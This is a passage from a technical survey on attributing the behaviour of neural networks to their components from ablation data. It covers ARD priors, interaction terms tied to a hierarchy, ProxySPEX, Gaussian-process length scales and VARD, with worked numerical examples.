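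Their sorting method compares two searches. One starts from the normal run and corrupts connections, while the other starts from a corrupted run and restores them. Corruption misses some or all of the connections in an OR gate, and restoration misses some or all of those in an AND gate. A connection found only by restoration is therefore classified as OR, and one found only by corruption as AND. Connections in an additive gate are found by both. The classification is sensitive to how many connections each search keeps, because a weak additive connection may be kept by one search and narrowly excluded by the other.

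A model can also predict well and still miss redundant heads. At an ablation rate of 5%, a single head with an effect of 1 adds 0.0475 to the output's variance. A redundant pair with the same joint effect adds only 0.0025, because both heads are rarely ablated together. A model that missed the pair would lose very little predictive accuracy, so COAR's correlations don't show that its lists are complete.

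In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show how much a model can gain by including interactions. They deleted random halves of the words, sentences or image patches in an input and recorded the model's output. They then fitted gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits first on whether one word is present and then on whether another is present can represent an interaction between the two. ProxySPEX extracts these interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the full fit on the two datasets where they checked.

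Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² on new masks was on average about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's. With more runs, the lasso's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving. This would be expected if the lasso had already estimated the additive part and only the interactions remained. SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, needed about ten times as many runs as ProxySPEX and was often worse than the lasso when runs were few, so a method that allows interactions also needs a good way to search for them.

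ProxySPEX relies on a hierarchy among interactions. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time from each of the strongest terms and found that more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the strongest. This figure somewhat overstates the hierarchy among interactions, because it includes single words, whose only smaller subset is the constant term. But nearly every strong term could also be built up one member at a time through sets that were themselves strong.

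They measured this hierarchy for words and image patches, and tested attention heads separately. The test used three groups of three layers, from the start, middle and end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the heads. They fitted the lasso and ProxySPEX to the results and used each fit to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than the lasso's in every comparison. With so few questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the consistency of the result is more convincing than the size of any one difference.

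Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers. The ablation procedure may account for some of this strength. Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the ablated ones, so removing one head changed the contribution of all the others in that layer. This scaling does not obviously explain why the interactions grew with depth.

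The COAR and ProxySPEX results are compatible. The earlier estimates for COAR imply that an additive fit with perfect weights would explain between 53% and 81% of the variance, depending on the network. That is enough for useful predictions but leaves room for gains of the size Butler and colleagues found. An additive model is a reasonable place to start, but if its accuracy plateaus, it makes more sense to add interactions than to collect more runs for the same model.

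### Adding interactions to ARD

ARD can include interactions without changing its fitting method, because a product of two masks is just another column of X. The model becomes

y = Σ wⱼmⱼ + Σ wⱼₖmⱼmₖ + ε,

where mⱼ is component j's mask with its mean subtracted, and the second sum covers every pair. The difficulty is the number of pairs. The 96 heads in each of Butler and colleagues' groups form 4,560 pairs, and the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 form about 258 million. ARD keeps nearly a third of irrelevant columns, so it would list about 1,450 spurious pairs among the 96 heads alone.

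The hierarchy suggests tying the prior variance of each interaction to those of its parts:

vⱼₖ = c vⱼvₖ.

If either component's variance is zero, the model excludes the interaction too. The constant c sets how strong interactions usually are, and one can learn it by maximising the evidence. In DRD's terms, uⱼₖ = log c + uⱼ + uₖ, so this also couples variances, treating each interaction as a neighbour of its components.

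A small example shows the effect. Suppose the columns are orthogonal, the estimates are in units of their standard errors, and c = 0.05. This table compares the estimated interaction under ARD and under the tied prior:

| Estimates for the two heads | Estimate for the pair | ARD | Tied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.10 | 0 |

The tied prior shrinks the weaker interaction less because both heads clearly matter, and it removes the stronger one because neither head shows much effect on its own. An interaction between the two weak heads would need an estimate above 2.64 to stay in the model, compared with 1 under ARD. An irrelevant interaction between them would pass this cutoff about 0.8% of the time, compared with 32% for the ARD cutoff.

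The fit does not need a separate column for every pair. Let M be the matrix of centred masks and V the diagonal matrix of the components' variances, and define

G = MVMᵀ,  H = (M∘M)V²(M∘M)ᵀ,

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The covariance of the outputs is then

C = σ²I + G + (c/2)(G∘G − H).

This works because squaring a sum produces the square of each term plus twice the product of each pair. Subtracting the squares and halving the result leaves the sum of the pairwise products. The computation needed for C therefore grows with the number of components, not the number of pairs. One can estimate the individual interactions afterwards, and only for components that remain in the model.

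But the prior can remove the redundancies it should help find. In the either-head example at an ablation rate of 50%, the interaction and each head's own effect account for equal shares of the variance. At 10%, the interaction's standardised effect is three times as large as each head's own effect. The tied prior treats this pattern, a strong interaction between two seemingly weak heads, as noise. Butler and colleagues observed their hierarchy with masks that removed about half of the input, so it may not hold at the low ablation rates that image classifiers need.

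Some interactions have no hierarchy at any depth. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two heads is on, then at a rate of 50% neither head has any average effect and the interaction explains everything. Butler and colleagues likewise found that boosted trees do poorly on simulated interactions without strong subsets. Adding a small separate variance to each pair would allow exceptions:

vⱼₖ = c vⱼvₖ + dⱼₖ.

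The network's weights could help set dⱼₖ. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the main neurons write with the directions that later components read. Closer alignment correlated with stronger coupling in all four models (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82). A larger dⱼₖ for well-aligned pairs would let the model detect an interaction between two components that seem unimportant separately. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates nearly always combine heads with the same function, which would also support a larger dⱼₖ for similar heads. No one seems to have tested such a prior on ablation data.

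### Relevance as a length scale

A Gaussian process can model curves and interactions without listing them. ARD enters through the kernel, which gives each input its own length scale:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²/2lⱼ²).

Here s² sets the overall variance of the function and lⱼ sets how far input j must move to change the output substantially. If lⱼ is very large, the input has almost no effect on the kernel, so researchers often use 1/lⱼ as its relevance. They learn the length scales by maximising the evidence, as in ARD, with C = K + σ²I. Timans and colleagues distinguish this use of ARD from the relevance vector machine, which prunes basis functions and leaves the kernel's length scale fixed. In their experiments on house prices, the fixed length scale put the relevance vector machine at a disadvantage against Gaussian processes with learned length scales.

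For ablation masks, this kernel turns out to contain the tied prior. Two masks either agree on a component or differ, so each differing component multiplies the kernel by exp(−1/2lⱼ²). Coding "on" as 1 and "off" as −1 splits the function into a constant, single effects, pairs and larger groups. If the constant has prior variance v₀, then

vⱼ = v₀tⱼ,  vⱼₖ = v₀tⱼtₖ = vⱼvₖ/v₀,  tⱼ = tanh(1/4lⱼ²).

The pattern continues for larger groups. With every length scale equal to 1, tⱼ is 0.245, so a single effect has 24.5% of the constant's variance, a pair has 6.0% and a group of three has 1.5%. The Gaussian process therefore assumes a hierarchy of interactions automatically. It also has only one length scale per component, so a short one can mean a large separate effect, strong interactions or both.

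For recorded activations, which take many values, the length scale has a different weakness in that it favours inputs with curved effects over inputs with straight ones. Under the prior, the function's average squared slope along input j is s²/lⱼ². Matching this to the true function gives the rough rule 1/lⱼ ≈ (typical slope)/s.

Suppose two inputs range evenly from −1 to 1 and each contributes a variance of 1 to the output, the first through a straight line, √3x, and the second through a wave, √2 sin(2πx). The line's slope is 1.73 and the wave's typical slope is 6.28, so the second input gets about 3.6 times the relevance although both contribute the same variance. The rule may understate the gap, because a line has no bends, so a longer length scale with a larger s² can fit it equally well.

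Relevance of this kind measures sensitivity, so it is useful for finding latents whose effect changes rapidly, where a small edit could matter. To measure how much each latent contributes over its normal range, a better score is the variance of the fitted function when that latent changes and the others stay fixed.

Liu, Saha and Liang (2024), in *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination*, separate relevance from curvature more directly. Their method, VARD, models the output as a sum of one function per input:

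fⱼ(x) = βⱼ₀x + Σ βⱼₖhⱼₖ(x).

The hⱼₖ are curved basis functions, chosen to be uncorrelated with the linear part. The linear weight βⱼ₀ has one prior variance, and all the curved weights of input j share another. If both variances are zero, the input is irrelevant, and if only the curved weights' variance is zero, its effect is linear. An input with a strong linear effect therefore keeps a large linear variance even when other inputs have more curved effects.

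This would suit a latent that affects behaviour only up to a point, such as one that makes refusal more likely until the model is almost certain to refuse. A straight line would underestimate its effect at low activations and overestimate it at high ones. VARD would not help with ablation masks, because any function of a single on-off variable is linear. It also has no interaction terms, so it could not represent the either-head example.

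### Relevance priors inside neural networks

MacKay and Neal's original ARD was already a relevance prior for nonlinear networks. It gave each input its own prior variance, shared by all the weights from that input. Fitting these variances is harder in a nonlinear network than in linear regression because the average over weights has no closed form. MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian, while Neal used sampling.

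Here too, a large variance does not always mean a large effect. For example, the networks 10 tanh(0.1x) and 0.1 tanh(10x) each have one hidden unit. For inputs between −1 and 1, the first is almost a straight line from −1 to 1, while the second quickly levels off at −0.1 and 0.1. The second has an input weight 100 times larger but only about a tenth of the effect. A prior on the output weights discourages extreme cases like these, but an input with a sharply bending effect can still seem more relevant than one with a steady effect.

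A prior that groups weights by hidden unit instead of by input can remove whole units. The horseshoe and spike-and-slab networks mentioned earlier select units this way. Such a prior should cover both the incoming and outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, halving a unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so small incoming weights alone do not show that the unit is unimportant.

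A prior can also act on every weight separately. Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta (2026), in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models*, put a horseshoe prior on all the weights and biases of a network that generates random samples. These networks have no usable likelihood, so Sinha Roy and colleagues replace it with a score that compares generated samples with real data. Training alternates between noisy gradient steps for the weights and exact random draws for the variances. The goal is to train large networks from few samples, so sparsity is useful even if no one interprets the remaining weights.

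Attribution has a different goal, which is to find what an existing trained network uses. Pruning during training shows only what a network could do without. Suppose that ordinary training produces a network in which either A or B can supply an answer. Training again with a relevance prior might produce a network with only A, because keeping B lowers the evidence without improving the fit. We could correctly conclude that the task does not require B. But in the original network, B supplies the answer whenever A fails, so ablating A would leave the answer unchanged, whereas it would break the pruned network. B may also contribute to the original network's answer when both are working.

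The data also differ, because training usually fits the correct labels while attribution fits the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. A component that causes a mistake is relevant to the network's behaviour, but a prior applied during training would tend to remove it.

Compressing a network without retraining avoids replacing it with a different one, but the results can still mislead. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the final output margin fell by only 0.54. Judging the heads by the final output alone would greatly underestimate how much they normally contribute.

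For attribution, it therefore makes more sense to freeze the network and put the prior on a surrogate model of its ablation results. The surrogate can be a linear model with tied interactions, a Gaussian process or a small neural network. The surrogate's relevance scores describe the original network if it accurately predicts the results of new ablations at the rates of interest.

ARD remains difficult to apply to all the weights of a deep network. Timans and colleagues call this a principal limitation of their method, because its exact updates require the output to be linear in the weights. They suggest that wider use will probably require variational methods, which approximate the exact posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it as closely as possible.

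They tried one such method, the Bayesian Learning Rule, on the house-price data. It approximated the posterior over the weights, while the usual EM updates learned the prior and noise variances. The table gives the average prediction error over ten trials, with standard deviations:

| Posterior | Clean data | 10% of outputs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.31 ± 0.43 | 4.75 ± 1.00 |
| Variational | 4.05 ± 0.70 | 4.29 ± 0.66 |

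The variational version was less accurate on clean data, and its apparent advantage on corrupted data is small compared with the variation between trials. The model was still linear in its weights, so an exact answer was available for comparison. The test therefore shows how the approximation affects accuracy in a case where it isn't needed. It doesn't show how well the same updates would work in a deep network, where the posterior can have many separate peaks.
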